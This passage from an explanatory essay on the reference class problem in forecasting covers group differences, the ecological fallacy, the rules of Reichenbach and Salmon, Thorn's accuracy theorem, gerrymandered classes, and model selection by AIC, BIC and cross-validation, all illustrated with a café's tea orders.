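Some of the variance within countries is noise, because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Falk and colleagues note that two answers from the same person typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the countries' share from about 10% to between 17% and 20%, and they are confident that the true figure is below 50%. The corrected share is more relevant for predicting someone's lasting tastes, but the uncorrected share is more relevant for predicting a single answer, because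 that answer includes the noise.

More details about each person helped only moderately. When Falk and colleagues combined country with sex, age and self-rated maths skill, they explained 11% to 17% of the variance, depending on the trait. Replacing country with the person's region within it raised this to between 17% and 22%.

A group difference can also be nearly universal and still be little help in predicting what one person will do. Women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of the countries, but the average gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a random man is more willing to take risks than a random woman about 56% of the time.

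Some pairs of groups differ much more than these overall shares suggest. Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia was 0.94 standard deviations higher than in South America. If we again assume bell curves, a random person from the first group is more patient than a random South American about three times in four. The 13.5% for patience covers all 76 countries, and most pairs differ less than this one.

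For ethnic groups within a country, the shares are smaller still. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) analysed answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people about family, religion, work and politics. The paper used the fixation index, a measure from genetics, to calculate the share of all disagreement that lies between groups. A 2016 summary by the same researchers, *Breakdowns of social consensus*, explains the index using two Ethiopian groups, the Amhara and the Oromo, who are asked whether children should be obedient. The index is 0 if two thirds of each group say yes, and 1 if all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no. For yes-or-no questions, it is the same ratio that came to 1% for student status in the café example.

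Across 76 countries the average index was 0.012, so 1.2% of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups and the rest was within them. When Desmet and colleagues compared countries instead, the figure was 7.4%. Ethnicity was still a statistically significant predictor for 43% of the questions, far more than the 5% expected by chance. But age, sex, education and income together explained only 2.7% of the variance in a typical answer, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%.

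A 1.2% share of the variance looks small partly because variance is measured in squares. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and half of all the people say yes. A 1.2% share then means that about 55.5% of one group and 44.5% of the other say yes. Knowing a person's group lets a forecaster guess the answer correctly about 55.5% of the time instead of 50%. At 7.4%, the two groups' figures are about 64% and 36%. These gaps are large enough to show up in an opinion poll, but a forecaster would still be wrong about many individuals.

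Small differences between groups can also have large consequences for a society. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more, even though the overlap was small everywhere. But this finding is about countries, and it doesn't help predict one person's answer.

### Guessing the group from many tastes

Other research seems to show that groups differ greatly in their tastes. Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, used machine learning to guess whether Americans were rich or poor, liberal or conservative, and so on from what they bought, watched and believed. They mostly found that these groups had not grown further apart over the decades, but their programs could still identify a person's group quite accurately. From the full list of a person's purchases and possessions, the programs could tell whether the household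 was in the top or bottom quarter by income 85% to 89% of the time. The study used equal numbers of rich and poor, so blind guessing would have been right half the time.

The programs predicted each person's income group from thousands of facts about them. A forecaster like the café's owner has to predict a particular choice from the group alone, so the programs' accuracy doesn't show that income is an equally good guide to what someone will buy.

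Predictions from a single taste were much less accurate than predictions from the full list. In 2016 the brand that best predicted income was the iPhone, and knowing only whether someone owned one was enough to identify their income group correctly 69.8% of the time. In 2009 the television programme that best separated liberals from conservatives was *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show. Predictions of a person's political group were right 57% of the time when based only on whether they watched it, compared with 71% when based on the full list of programmes they watched.

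Many weak clues can add up. Suppose two groups of equal size answer 101 yes-or-no questions. On each question, 55% of the first group and 45% of the second say yes, and within each group a person's answers are independent of one another. One answer lets you guess the person's group correctly 55% of the time. Going with the majority of 25 answers raises that to about 69%, and using all 101 raises it to about 84%. But knowing the person's group still lets you guess any one answer correctly only 55% of the time.

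Real tastes are correlated, so adding more of them improves a guess less than it would if they were independent. In 1992, knowing whether someone owned a built-in dishwasher was enough to guess their income group correctly 72.2% of the time, and knowing whether they used dishwasher detergent was enough 71.3% of the time, but someone who already knows about the dishwasher learns little from the detergent. Bertrand and Kamenica note that some of these differences probably reflect what people can afford rather than what they like.

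How well you can guess a person's choice from their group depends on how common the choice is. With two equal groups, the accuracy of guessing the group from one yes-or-no fact is one half plus half the gap between the groups' shares. An accuracy of 57% means that the shares of conservatives and liberals who watched *The O'Reilly Factor* differed by 14 percentage points. Suppose the shares were 15% and 1%. The best guess for anyone in either group is that they don't watch it, which is right 92% of the time overall. Knowing each person's politics wouldn't raise that accuracy, but it would improve the Brier score slightly, from 0.074 to 0.069.

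For the iPhone, the gap was about 40 points. If 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor owned one, knowing a person's income group would raise the share of correct guesses about ownership from 60% to 70%. A few products divide groups sharply. In 2004, 76% of the women in Bertrand and Kamenica's main survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss, so a forecaster who knew only that someone was a woman could have predicted her use fairly well.

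### Correlations across regions and across people

A forecaster sometimes has no record of individuals at all, only averages for places. Suppose a café chain has two branches with 1,000 customers each. At one branch 60% of the customers are students and 45% of the orders are for tea. At the other, 20% are students and 35% of the orders are for tea. It looks as if students like tea. But the same totals are possible if students order less tea than other customers at both branches:

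| Branch | Students ordering tea | Others ordering tea | All customers ordering tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 students, 400 others | 40% | 52.5% | 45% |
| 200 students, 800 others | 25% | 37.5% | 35% |

In this invented case, everyone at the first branch likes tea more, perhaps because its coffee is bad. The branch totals show how many students there are and how many teas were sold, but not how many students ordered tea, which you need to know for direct inference.

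The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a correlation across places also holds across people. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. Among people aged 10 and over, about 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. But when Robinson compared the percentages for the 48 states, the correlation was −0.526, and across the nine census divisions it was −0.619. Someone with only the regional figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than people born in the country.

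A correlation between group averages can have the same direction as the correlation between individuals but a very different strength. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions.

Robinson also gave an equation for the relation between the two kinds of correlation. Let r be the correlation across all individuals and v the average correlation among individuals within the same region. Let a and b be the shares of variance in the two traits that lie between regions. Then:

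correlation across regions = (r − v√((1 − a)(1 − b))) / √(ab)

If a and b are small, the equation divides by a small number. Suppose 2% of the variance in each trait lies between regions. The divisor is then 0.02, and a remainder of only 0.01 in the numerator gives a regional correlation of 0.5. Averaging by region removes most of the variation among people, and the small differences that remain between regions can be almost perfectly correlated.

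The equation also explains the reversed sign for immigrants. It can give a negative regional correlation alongside a positive individual one only if v is larger than r, so the link between foreign birth and illiteracy must have been stronger among people in the same region than in the country as a whole. The national link was weaker because immigrants tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low. Robinson wrote elsewhere in the paper that correlations within regions are never larger than the overall one, but his example contradicts this.

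He concluded that regional correlations cannot stand in for individual ones, but he went too far in hoping to stop researchers from computing "meaningless correlations". According to Harvard Medical School, a team at Harvard's school of public health later re-examined his study and accepted his calculations, but thought other researchers had read too much into them. Comparisons between places can show what affects an average even when the effect is hard to see in individuals. Kucharski quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who wrote in 1985 that researchers had found it almost impossible to link a person's diet to their cholesterol level within one population, but easy to link average diet to average cholesterol across populations. A health ministry that wants to lower the national average could reasonably start from the comparison between countries, but that comparison would give a doctor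 little help in predicting one patient's cholesterol from his diet.

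## Choosing between a broad class and a narrow one

The owner now knows how much each attribute improves her forecasts on average, but she must still choose one of four frequencies for Ana. The best-known advice is Reichenbach's, to pick "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". The owner has 2,000 orders from students, so under this rule she would use 0.30 rather than 0.40. If she also trusts the figure for the 20 students who visit in the evening, she would use 0.55.

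The rule favors the narrower class because a broad one includes people who differ from the person in ways that matter. An insurer who knows that a 50-year-old man has tuberculosis would lose money by charging him the price for 50-year-old men in general. This seems so obvious that the rule's supporters rarely argued for it. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (2017), lists seven works that recommend the rule, including one of his own, and says that none takes much care to defend it.

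Thorn points out that the rule of preferring the narrower class doesn't follow from the principle that people should use all their evidence, even in the precise form the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave it. In Carnap's version, your probability for a claim should equal the probability you would earlier have given it on the supposition of everything you now know. Suppose 60% of people in a class do X, 90% of those in a narrower class do X, and you learn that someone belongs to both. Carnap's principle leads to 0.9 only if you would already have given 0.9 on that supposition, and it doesn't require you to.

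### Why narrower classes give more accurate forecasts

Thorn therefore argues for the rule on grounds of accuracy. His theorem starts from a population model that includes a set of individuals, such as the café's 10,000 customers, and a target class, here the 4,000 who ordered tea. The model also includes a partition, which divides everyone into groups that don't overlap and are as fine as the forecaster can make them. If the owner can tell only who is a student and who came in the evening, her partition has four groups.

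| Group | Customers | Tea orders | Share ordering tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, evening | 20 | 11 | 0.550 |
| Students, other times | 1,980 | 589 | 0.297 |
| Other customers, evening | 1,480 | 889 | 0.601 |
| Other customers, other times | 6,520 | 2,511 | 0.385 |

The forecaster has to estimate the probability that each customer will choose tea. Thorn compares only "principled" forecasters, who give the same probability to any two people in the same group of the partition. Without this restriction, the winner would be a forecaster who happened to assign a probability of 1 to every tea drinker and 0 to every coffee drinker, despite having no way to tell them apart.

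Accuracy has to be measured with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by announcing the probability she believes. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is proper, but a rule that uses the unsquared gap is not. If an owner believes that the probability of tea is 0.30, her expected loss under the unsquared rule is 0.42 when she announces 0.30 and 0.30 when she announces 0, so she does better by misreporting her belief.

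Under these conditions, no principled forecaster can get a better total score than one who assigns each person the frequency in their own group. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, as the Brier score is, every other principled forecaster does worse in at least one group and better in none.

The proof is short. Take a group of n people, a share p of whom order tea, and suppose the forecaster says f for all of them. Their total score is:

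n × [p × (score for f if tea) + (1 − p) × (score for f if coffee)]

The bracketed term is also the score that someone who believed the probability was p would expect from forecasting f. By definition, a proper scoring rule makes that score best when f equals p. Forecasting each group's own frequency therefore gives the best score in every group, and so in the whole population.

For the 20 evening students, forecasting 0.55 gives an average Brier score of 0.2475. Forecasting 0.60 gives 0.25, forecasting the base rate of 0.40 gives 0.27, and forecasting 0.30 gives 0.31. Over all 10,000 customers, an owner scores 0.2318 if she uses the four groups, 0.2329 if she uses only the time of visit, and 0.2400 if she uses only the base rate.

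For these 20 evening customers, the frequency for students gives worse forecasts than the base rate, even though students are the narrower class. Using it still improves the total score for the 2,000 students as a whole. The theorem supports using the finest group with a known frequency, but it doesn't imply that each step towards that group improves the forecasts for everyone.

The total counts all customers equally, but Thorn notes that the result also holds within each group separately. So if the owner cares twice as much about evening customers, she still can't improve on the frequencies for the two evening groups. A second theorem covers people whom the forecaster can describe only partly. If the owner knows that a customer is a student but not when he came in, her best forecast is 0.30.

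### What the theorem assumes

Above all, the theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the frequencies exactly. The owner knows that 11 of the 20 evening students in her record ordered tea, so 0.55 is the best single forecast for those 20 orders. But to forecast a future order from Ana, she needs the frequency among evening students in general, and 20 orders give only a rough estimate of it.

Thorn extends the theorem to forecasters who must estimate the frequency in a class. They use the expected frequency, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Using the expected frequency in the narrowest class gives the best expected accuracy, but Thorn concedes that the value of this result depends on how good the expectations are.

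He also shows how to get an expected frequency when the figure for a narrow class is vague. Bill belongs to a company of 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers. He is also one of the ten soldiers in its command unit, where either two or three are non-commissioned officers, but nobody knows which. Thorn considers every group of ten that someone could form from the company. Among the groups with two or three such officers, about 53% have two and 47% have three. The expected frequency in the unit is therefore about 0.247, close to the company's 0.25. (His paper gives 0.2485, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.)

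This calculation treats the command unit's members as if they were drawn at random, but armies don't choose them that way. Thorn would answer that a forecaster who knows nothing more about the unit has no better place to start. That seems right, but anyone who knows a little about armies already knows more than that about the unit.

The theorem also applies only to totals, or to the expected score for someone drawn at random from the population, so it cannot guarantee that 0.55 will score better than 0.40 for Ana. If she orders coffee, 0.55 scores about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.16 for 0.40. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who forecasts for many people at once but cannot solve it for a single individual.

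### The class of one

The narrowest class that contains Ana contains only her. The frequency of tea orders in that class is 1 if she orders tea and 0 if she doesn't. An owner who always preferred the narrower class would therefore have to know Ana's order before forecasting it.

Reichenbach's wording avoids this, since before Ana orders, nobody has statistics on the class. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg gave a more exact answer. He represented a forecaster's knowledge of each class as a range of possible frequencies, and he let a narrower class override a broader one only if its range excluded a value that the broader class's range allowed. In an example from Thorn, 25% of Californians have a degree, and the forecaster knows only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do. Since 25% lies inside that range, the forecaster can still use it for a southern Californian. The range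 for the class that contains only Ana runs from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing, so the forecaster keeps 0.55.

Thorn thinks Kyburg's insistence on ranges is arbitrary, and he uses expected frequencies here too. Each of the 20 evening students forms a class of one. Eleven of these classes have a tea frequency of 1, and the other nine have a frequency of 0. If the owner has no reason to think Ana differs from the 20, the expected frequency in Ana's own class is 11/20, or 0.55. The class of one then gives the same forecast as the class of 20, so preferring it does no harm.

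### How reliable is reliable enough

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objects that the two aims of Reichenbach's rule, a narrow class and reliable statistics, conflict. Narrowing the class usually makes its statistics less reliable, and the rule doesn't say how much of one aim to give up for the other. Reichenbach knew this, and held that practical considerations often decide the choice of class. He also held that probabilities strictly belong only to long series of events, so that talk of a single event's probability is "fictitious".

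If practical considerations determine which class to use, the right class depends on the stakes. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) describes a surveillance video that shows 18 of 20 cars going through a red light, which suggests a 90% chance that the defendant's car did too. Twenty cars may be enough for a council deciding whether to send the driver a road safety leaflet, but a court deciding whether to convict him should want far more. Two people with the same video could therefore both follow Reichenbach's rule and reach different probabilities that the driver ran the light, even though the stakes have no effect on whether he did.

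A defender can reply that a vague rule is still useful. With 2,000 students on record, their figure is clearly reliable enough to replace the one for all customers. As Franklin notes, statisticians can also measure how uncertain a frequency is, so a forecaster can report 90% with a margin of error and let the council and the court decide whether that is good enough. This is sensible, but it means the rule alone doesn't settle which class to use.

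There may also be no narrowest class. In a version of Venn's Madeira example, Hájek supposes that we have reliable figures for Englishmen who visit Madeira and for consumptives who visit it, but none for consumptive Englishmen. Neither class lies inside the other, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use for John Smith. According to Thorn, Reichenbach told forecasters to make no judgement in such cases. Thorn finds this too cautious, and argues that Hájek's doubts about direct inference rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version of it.

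Comparing the sizes of the two classes doesn't settle which one to use. The café has fewer evening visitors than students, but that reflects its opening hours and neighbourhood, not who likes tea. Ana's case is less difficult than Smith's because the owner has a record, though a short one, of students who visit in the evening.

### The broadest homogeneous class

Salmon proposed the opposite rule, that a forecaster should choose the broadest homogeneous class that contains the person. A class is homogeneous if no further relevant attribute divides it into parts with different frequencies.

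An attribute is statistically relevant to a choice within a class if members who have the attribute make that choice at a different rate from the class as a whole. In Salmon's notation, C is relevant to B within A if P(A.C, B) ≠ P(A, B), where A.C is the class of members of A who have C. Among students, visiting in the evening is relevant to ordering tea, because 55% of students who visit in the evening order it, compared with 30% of all students.

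His example is John Smith, whose chance of living another ten years we want to know. We would consider his age, sex, occupation and health, but not his eye colour or licence plate number. This narrows the class from Americans to American men, and eventually to 42-year-old American male steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. We would not narrow it further to those with blue eyes, because we expect them to die at the same rate as the rest.

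Salmon came to the subject through a puzzle about explanation. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't take it. The high recovery rate among people who take vitamin C is accurate, but the vitamin doesn't explain why one of them, John Jones, recovered.

Dividing a class by an irrelevant attribute wastes evidence. Suppose the owner divides her 2,000 students by whether their receipt number is odd, whether their first name has an even number of letters, and three similar attributes. Five two-way splits produce 32 groups of about 62 students. If these attributes are unrelated to what students order, the true figure is still about 0.30 in every group, but the standard error of the observed share rises from one percentage point to nearly six. The owner would estimate 0.24 for some students and 0.36 for others because of sampling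 error alone.

Thorn's theorem does not rule out dividing students by receipt number, because it assumes exact frequencies. For the orders already in the record, this division cannot make the score worse. It does harm when the owner uses the chance differences between the groups to forecast new orders. A forecaster who relies on the theorem therefore also needs something like Salmon's ban on irrelevant attributes.

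The two rules often lead to the same class. As Thorn observes, if a class is not homogeneous, Salmon's rule requires the forecaster to use some part of it, and a class is not homogeneous if reliable figures for it differ from those for one of its parts. Both rules would move the owner from customers in general to a narrower class.

Salmon's rule can also end in a tie. He imagines an endless series of draws from an urn. Red comes up in a quarter of the draws whose number is prime and in three quarters of the draws whose number is even, with no further pattern in either set, so both classes are homogeneous. The second draw is the only one in both classes, because 2 is the only even prime, so their overlap is too small to supply a useful frequency. Salmon accepts that nothing decides whether the probability of red on that draw is one quarter or three quarters.

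### Can anyone check that a class is homogeneous?

Finite data can show beyond reasonable doubt that a class is not homogeneous, but they cannot show that it is. To establish that students are a homogeneous class, the owner would have to show that no attribute changes their frequency of 0.30. If an attribute divides the students into two halves of 1,000, the gap between the halves has a standard error of about two percentage points, so she couldn't tell a real gap of that size from no gap. If she tests 100 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look relevant by chance.

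Lehman's 1972 reply to Salmon, also called *Statistical Explanation*, argues that scientific explanations cannot in general meet the requirement of homogeneity. Salmon had already made some allowance for this. He called a class epistemically homogeneous if we know or suspect that something divides it but don't know what. Doctors in his day believed that some causal factor determined which streptococcus infections penicillin would cure, but they hadn't found it. He called a class practically homogeneous if we know what would divide it but dividing it is too much trouble. Someone who could measure exactly how a coin leaves the hand might be able to predict how it will land, but nobody does this before a bet.

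With these allowances, a forecaster can use the rule, but as with Reichenbach's rule, the right class depends on what she knows and how much effort she will make. Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, insists that a class is not truly homogeneous just because we don't know how to divide it. His best examples of truly homogeneous classes come from physics, such as a sample of radioactive atoms in which no attribute seems to distinguish the atoms that will decay first. Café customers are unlikely to be like that. Determinists, as Salmon describes them, think that causes always settle which members of a class have a property. If they are right, the only truly homogeneous classes of customers are those in which everyone orders tea or everyone orders coffee.

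### Choosing the relevant attributes

Franklin offers a more practical version, in which an attribute is relevant to an outcome if the two are correlated, so that knowing the attribute gives some information about the outcome. The right reference class is then the people who share all the relevant attributes with the person in question. Franklin endorses Reichenbach's rule, except that he says nobody should narrow a class by attributes that make no difference to the outcome.

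An attribute can be useless because it has no correlation with the outcome or because it repeats what the forecaster already knows. Carrying a student card is probably correlated with ordering coffee at the café, but once the owner knows that Ana is a student, learning that she carries a card adds little to the prediction.

Franklin's main example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler. The court needed to estimate how much heroin he had carried through New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount that officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so the court could have looked at toll collectors instead. Franklin thinks it was reasonable to believe, even before looking at any data, that the smuggling was relevant and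 the day job wasn't.

Such beliefs can be wrong, and Franklin wants experts or opposing lawyers to test them. In this case, officers had caught every smuggler in the court's class, but they had missed Shonubi on his seven earlier trips. If people with smaller loads are harder to catch, the average was too high for those trips. In that case, being caught was a relevant attribute, and the court had no figures for smugglers who weren't caught.

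Two attributes can also be relevant together when neither is relevant alone, as Franklin mentions. Suppose a second café has equal numbers of locals and tourists, with each group split evenly between weekdays and weekends. Locals order tea 60% of the time on weekdays and 20% at weekends, and tourists do the reverse. Locals, tourists, weekday customers and weekend customers therefore each order tea 40% of the time overall. An owner who tested one attribute at a time would wrongly conclude that all her customers form a homogeneous class.

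Franklin limits his rule to intersections with enough people for a reliable estimate. When there are too few, he falls back on classes defined by only some of the relevant attributes, and he considers how to combine their figures an unsolved problem.

### Gerrymandered classes

Forecasters can gerrymander a reference class, as politicians do an electoral district, by drawing its borders to produce the result they want. In an example from Thorn, 70% of dachshunds live for at least twelve years, and Flint is a dachshund. A forecaster could form a class from Flint and all the dachshunds that will die before they are twelve. If there are 100 dachshunds, 30 of them will die early, so the new class contains either 30 dogs, none of which reaches twelve, or 31 dogs, of which only Flint does. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, so a forecaster who always preferred the narrower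 class would have to put Flint's chance of reaching twelve at no more than 1 in 31.

The same trick works in the other direction. If a class is made up of Flint and the dachshunds that reach twelve, at least 70 of its 71 members reach twelve. The café's owner could put Ana in a class with the 600 students who ordered tea and conclude that she is almost certain to order tea, or put her with the 1,400 who ordered coffee and conclude the same about coffee. Anyone can construct such classes for any person and any outcome, so a rule that allows them gives no guidance.

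Thorn points out that direct inference assumes that, as far as the forecaster knows, the individual is as likely to have the property as a random member of the class. The forecaster knows that this is false for the gerrymandered class, because the other dogs were included because they will die young, while Flint was included by name. Under Thorn's remedy, the forecaster must ignore any frequency that she could work out only by treating the individual separately from everyone else. Salmon's theory excludes many of these classes in another way, by allowing a forecaster to divide a class only by attributes that she can identify without looking at the outcome.

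Forecasters can gerrymander the outcome too. In Thorn's example, more than 90% of Mondays are working days, so more than 90% are either working days or Aristotle's birthday. If next Monday is a public holiday, someone who applied the second figure to it would conclude that it is very probably Aristotle's birthday.

### The forecast for Ana

Under Reichenbach's rule, the owner starts with the average for all customers, 0.40, and moves to the average for the 20 students who visit in the evening, 0.55, if she considers 20 people enough. Franklin's rule leads to the same group on the same condition, because student status and time of visit both affect what customers order.

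The change makes tea the best single guess instead of coffee, but the owner should start the pot early either way, since both figures are above one third.

Salmon's rule might lead to a different row. Students are not a homogeneous class, since evening students order tea far more often than other students, but evening visitors may be one. The frequency of tea orders is 0.55 among the 20 evening students and 0.60 among all evening visitors, a difference of one order in 20. If the owner attributes this difference to chance, student status is irrelevant among evening visitors, and the broadest homogeneous class that contains Ana is all 1,500 of them. The owner would then forecast 0.60. Choosing between the two figures hardly changes the forecast for Ana, but 0.55 is based on only 20 orders, while 0.60 is based on 1,500.

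### The Cosmos Club

In 1995, the day before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin (not the Franklin of the intersection rule) gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. He replied that all the club's attendants were in uniform and that one of them could help her. The club had elected him its first African American member in 1962 (Ayee 2015, *ABC's of John Hope Franklin*).

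Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, writes that the woman clearly made some kind of mistake but doesn't seem to have neglected the base rate. Very few of the club's members were Black, and nearly all of its many attendants were, so a Black man in the lobby was far more likely to be an attendant than a member. Gendler suggests that this probability was perhaps high enough to make it rational to take him for an employee despite his suit. She adds that the matter is more complicated, and the rest of her paper is about the mental costs of such associations for people who reject them.

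Reichenbach's rule gives a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 Black men were in the club that evening, of whom 40 were attendants and five were members or guests. The frequency of attendants among them is 40 in 45, or 0.89. But the woman could see that the man wasn't in uniform. If all 40 attendants were in uniform, the narrower class of Black men out of uniform contains only the five members and guests, so the frequency of attendants in it is zero despite the high base rate. Even if one attendant had been working in a suit, the frequency in the narrower class would be only one in six, or 0.17.

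If every attendant wears a uniform, nobody out of uniform is an attendant, whether Black or white, so race is informative only to someone who hasn't seen the historian's clothes. Under Salmon's rule, he therefore belongs in the broadest homogeneous class that contains him, which is everyone in the club who is out of uniform, regardless of race.

Even if the woman didn't know about the uniforms, and so had no figure for the narrower class, she was in a building full of uniformed attendants and could easily have looked. Salmon calls it a serious error to rely on a class that isn't homogeneous when neither ignorance nor practical difficulty prevents the forecaster from dividing it. The frequencies don't excuse her for overlooking John Hope Franklin's suit, though they can't show why she did. According to Ayee, Franklin himself told the story ten years later as an example of how firmly racist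 stereotypes about the social position of Black people persisted in American society.

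## Deciding how narrow to go when the data are few

In the café's record, 11 of the 20 students who came in the evening ordered tea, but chance could easily have made that count two or three higher or lower. The 95% Wilson interval for the share ordering tea, calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of samples, is 0.34 to 0.74. The larger groups have much narrower intervals, 0.575 to 0.625 for the 1,500 evening visitors and 0.28 to 0.32 for the 2,000 students.

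People in a narrower class are more like Ana, but there are fewer of them, so their frequency is less certain. The Brier score measures both problems on one scale. As before, forecasting f for a class whose true share is p adds a penalty of (f − p)² to the average score for that class. When the owner estimates f from n past members of the class, sampling error makes this penalty p(1 − p)/n on average. For the 20 evening students, that is about 0.012. If she uses the evening visitors' 0.60 instead, there is hardly any sampling error, and the penalty is (0.60 − p)².

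The broader class gives better forecasts on average if the true share among evening students is within 11 percentage points of 0.60, since 0.11² is also about 0.012. With 200 evening students on record, the margin would be about 3.5 points, and with 2,000 about one point. The owner doesn't know the true gap, though, only the observed gap of five points, which has a standard error of 11 points.

### A class as a statistical model

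Lawyers face the same choice with more at stake. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. Most American courts let such a claim reach a jury if studies show that the exposure at least doubled the risk, so her case depends heavily on what her risk was before the spill. Suppose her risk afterward was 3 in 1,000. Her lawyer compares her with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, whose risk is 1 in 1,000, and says the spill tripled her risk. The company's lawyer compares her with smokers, whose risk is 2 in 1,000, and says the spill raised her risk by only half.

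Lawyers propose plausible reference classes that conflict, and a jury's intuition is little help in choosing between them. Any jury would reject a class of women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red sedans, but, as Cheng points out, lawyers don't propose such classes.

Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. He gives the example of predicting students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very flexible curve can pass close to every point, but it also follows the random noise, so it predicts new students' grades badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the flexible curve.

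Statisticians have formulas for weighing fit against complexity. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, define in a form equivalent to this:

AIC = 2 × (number of adjustable quantities) − 2 × (log-likelihood of the best fit)

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the recorded data, and the log-likelihood is its natural logarithm. If x of n customers order tea and the model gives each customer a probability f of ordering it, the log-likelihood is x ln f + (n − x) ln(1 − f).

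The penalty of 2 corrects for testing a model on the data used to fit it. In large samples, a fitted frequency does better than the true frequency on the orders used to fit it, by an average of half a unit of log-likelihood, and worse on new orders by the same amount. The difference is one unit, or 2 on the doubled log-likelihood scale that the penalty uses.

The owner can use the AIC to decide whether evening students need their own frequency. Separating the 20 evening students from the other evening visitors raises twice the log-likelihood by about 0.2, which is less than the penalty of 2 for the extra frequency, so she should keep the two groups together at 0.60. If only eight of the 20 had ordered tea, the gain would have been more than 3 and she should have separated them. Separating the 20 from the other students raises twice the log-likelihood by about 5.4, which exceeds the penalty,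 so she should not treat all students as one class at 0.30.

Testing one pair of classes at a time can still leave her with two answers. Separating the 20 from all other customers improves the fit by only 1.8, so by that test she could also pool them with everyone else at 0.40. She can choose between the answers by comparing models of the whole record. The table shows how much worse each model fits than one with four separate groups, again in units of twice the log-likelihood.

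| How the model treats the 20 evening students | Frequencies fitted | Loss of fit | Penalty | Total | Forecast for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together with other evening visitors | 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 0.60 |
| As a separate group | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| Together with other students | 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 11.4 | 0.30 |
| Together with everyone, in a single class | 1 | 339.5 | 2 | 341.5 | 0.40 |

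The last model does badly mainly because it gives the wrong frequency for thousands of other customers. The first model's total is the lowest, but only slightly lower than the second's, so the result is weak evidence that student status makes no difference in the evening.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, replaces the AIC's penalty of 2 with the natural logarithm of the number of observations. For 2,000 students that is 7.6, more than the gain of 5.4, so an owner who used the BIC on students alone would leave the 20 at 0.30. For the whole record the penalty is 9.2 per frequency, and the totals for the first three models are 27.8, 36.8 and 33.1. Ana's forecast is therefore 0.60 under both criteria, though the second-best model differs. Statisticians use the AIC to estimate how well a model will predict new data and the BIC to estimate how probable the model is, so the AIC is better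 suited to the owner, who wants to predict new orders.

Cheng thinks courts can manage without a general solution to the reference class problem, because each side proposes a class and they only have to decide which of the two is better. He does not claim to have a general solution, since nobody knows how to find the best of all possible models.

### Franklin's case for smoothing

Franklin's account of relevant attributes is a reply to Cheng. He considers Cheng's method workable but prefers his own, feature selection. It's simpler, but for Ana it again gives the 20 evening students as the reference class.

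Franklin's other suggestion, which is more useful here, is that simple models predict well because they are usually smooth, meaning that the forecast changes little between similar cases. He doubts that they predict well because they have few adjustable quantities. Someone could build a family of curves from the wavy outline of a sheet of corrugated iron instead of from a straight line. The simplest curve would have as few adjustable quantities as a line, but nobody would expect it to predict anything.

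A forecaster can smooth directly by averaging nearby cases and giving the nearest the most weight. If Ana comes in at seven, the owner could count orders at seven fully, orders at six or eight a little less, and orders at noon hardly at all. The owner then doesn't need to decide whether the evening starts at five or six, only how quickly the weights should fall. Franklin recommends choosing that rate by cross-validation. To compare rates, the forecaster leaves out one case, predicts it from the others, and repeats this for every case.

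Cross-validation also works for choosing between classes. Predicting the 20 evening students' orders from their own frequency of 0.55 gives a Brier score of 0.2475, but that frequency includes the order being predicted. If the owner leaves out each student in turn, she forecasts a 10/19 probability of tea for every tea drinker and 11/19 for every coffee drinker, and the score rises to 0.274. Leaving out each student hardly changes the scores for the broader classes, which stay at about 0.25 for evening visitors, 0.27 for all customers and 0.31 for students. The 20 students' own frequency does slightly worse than the base rate, although 20 orders are too few to draw a firm conclusion from such a small difference.

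Franklin adds that complicated models sometimes predict better than simple ones, as machine-learning researchers have found, if something keeps them from fitting the noise. But he and Cheng disagree more about why these methods work than about what to do. In the café example, the AIC and cross-validation both lead to 0.60.

### Classes invented after seeing the data

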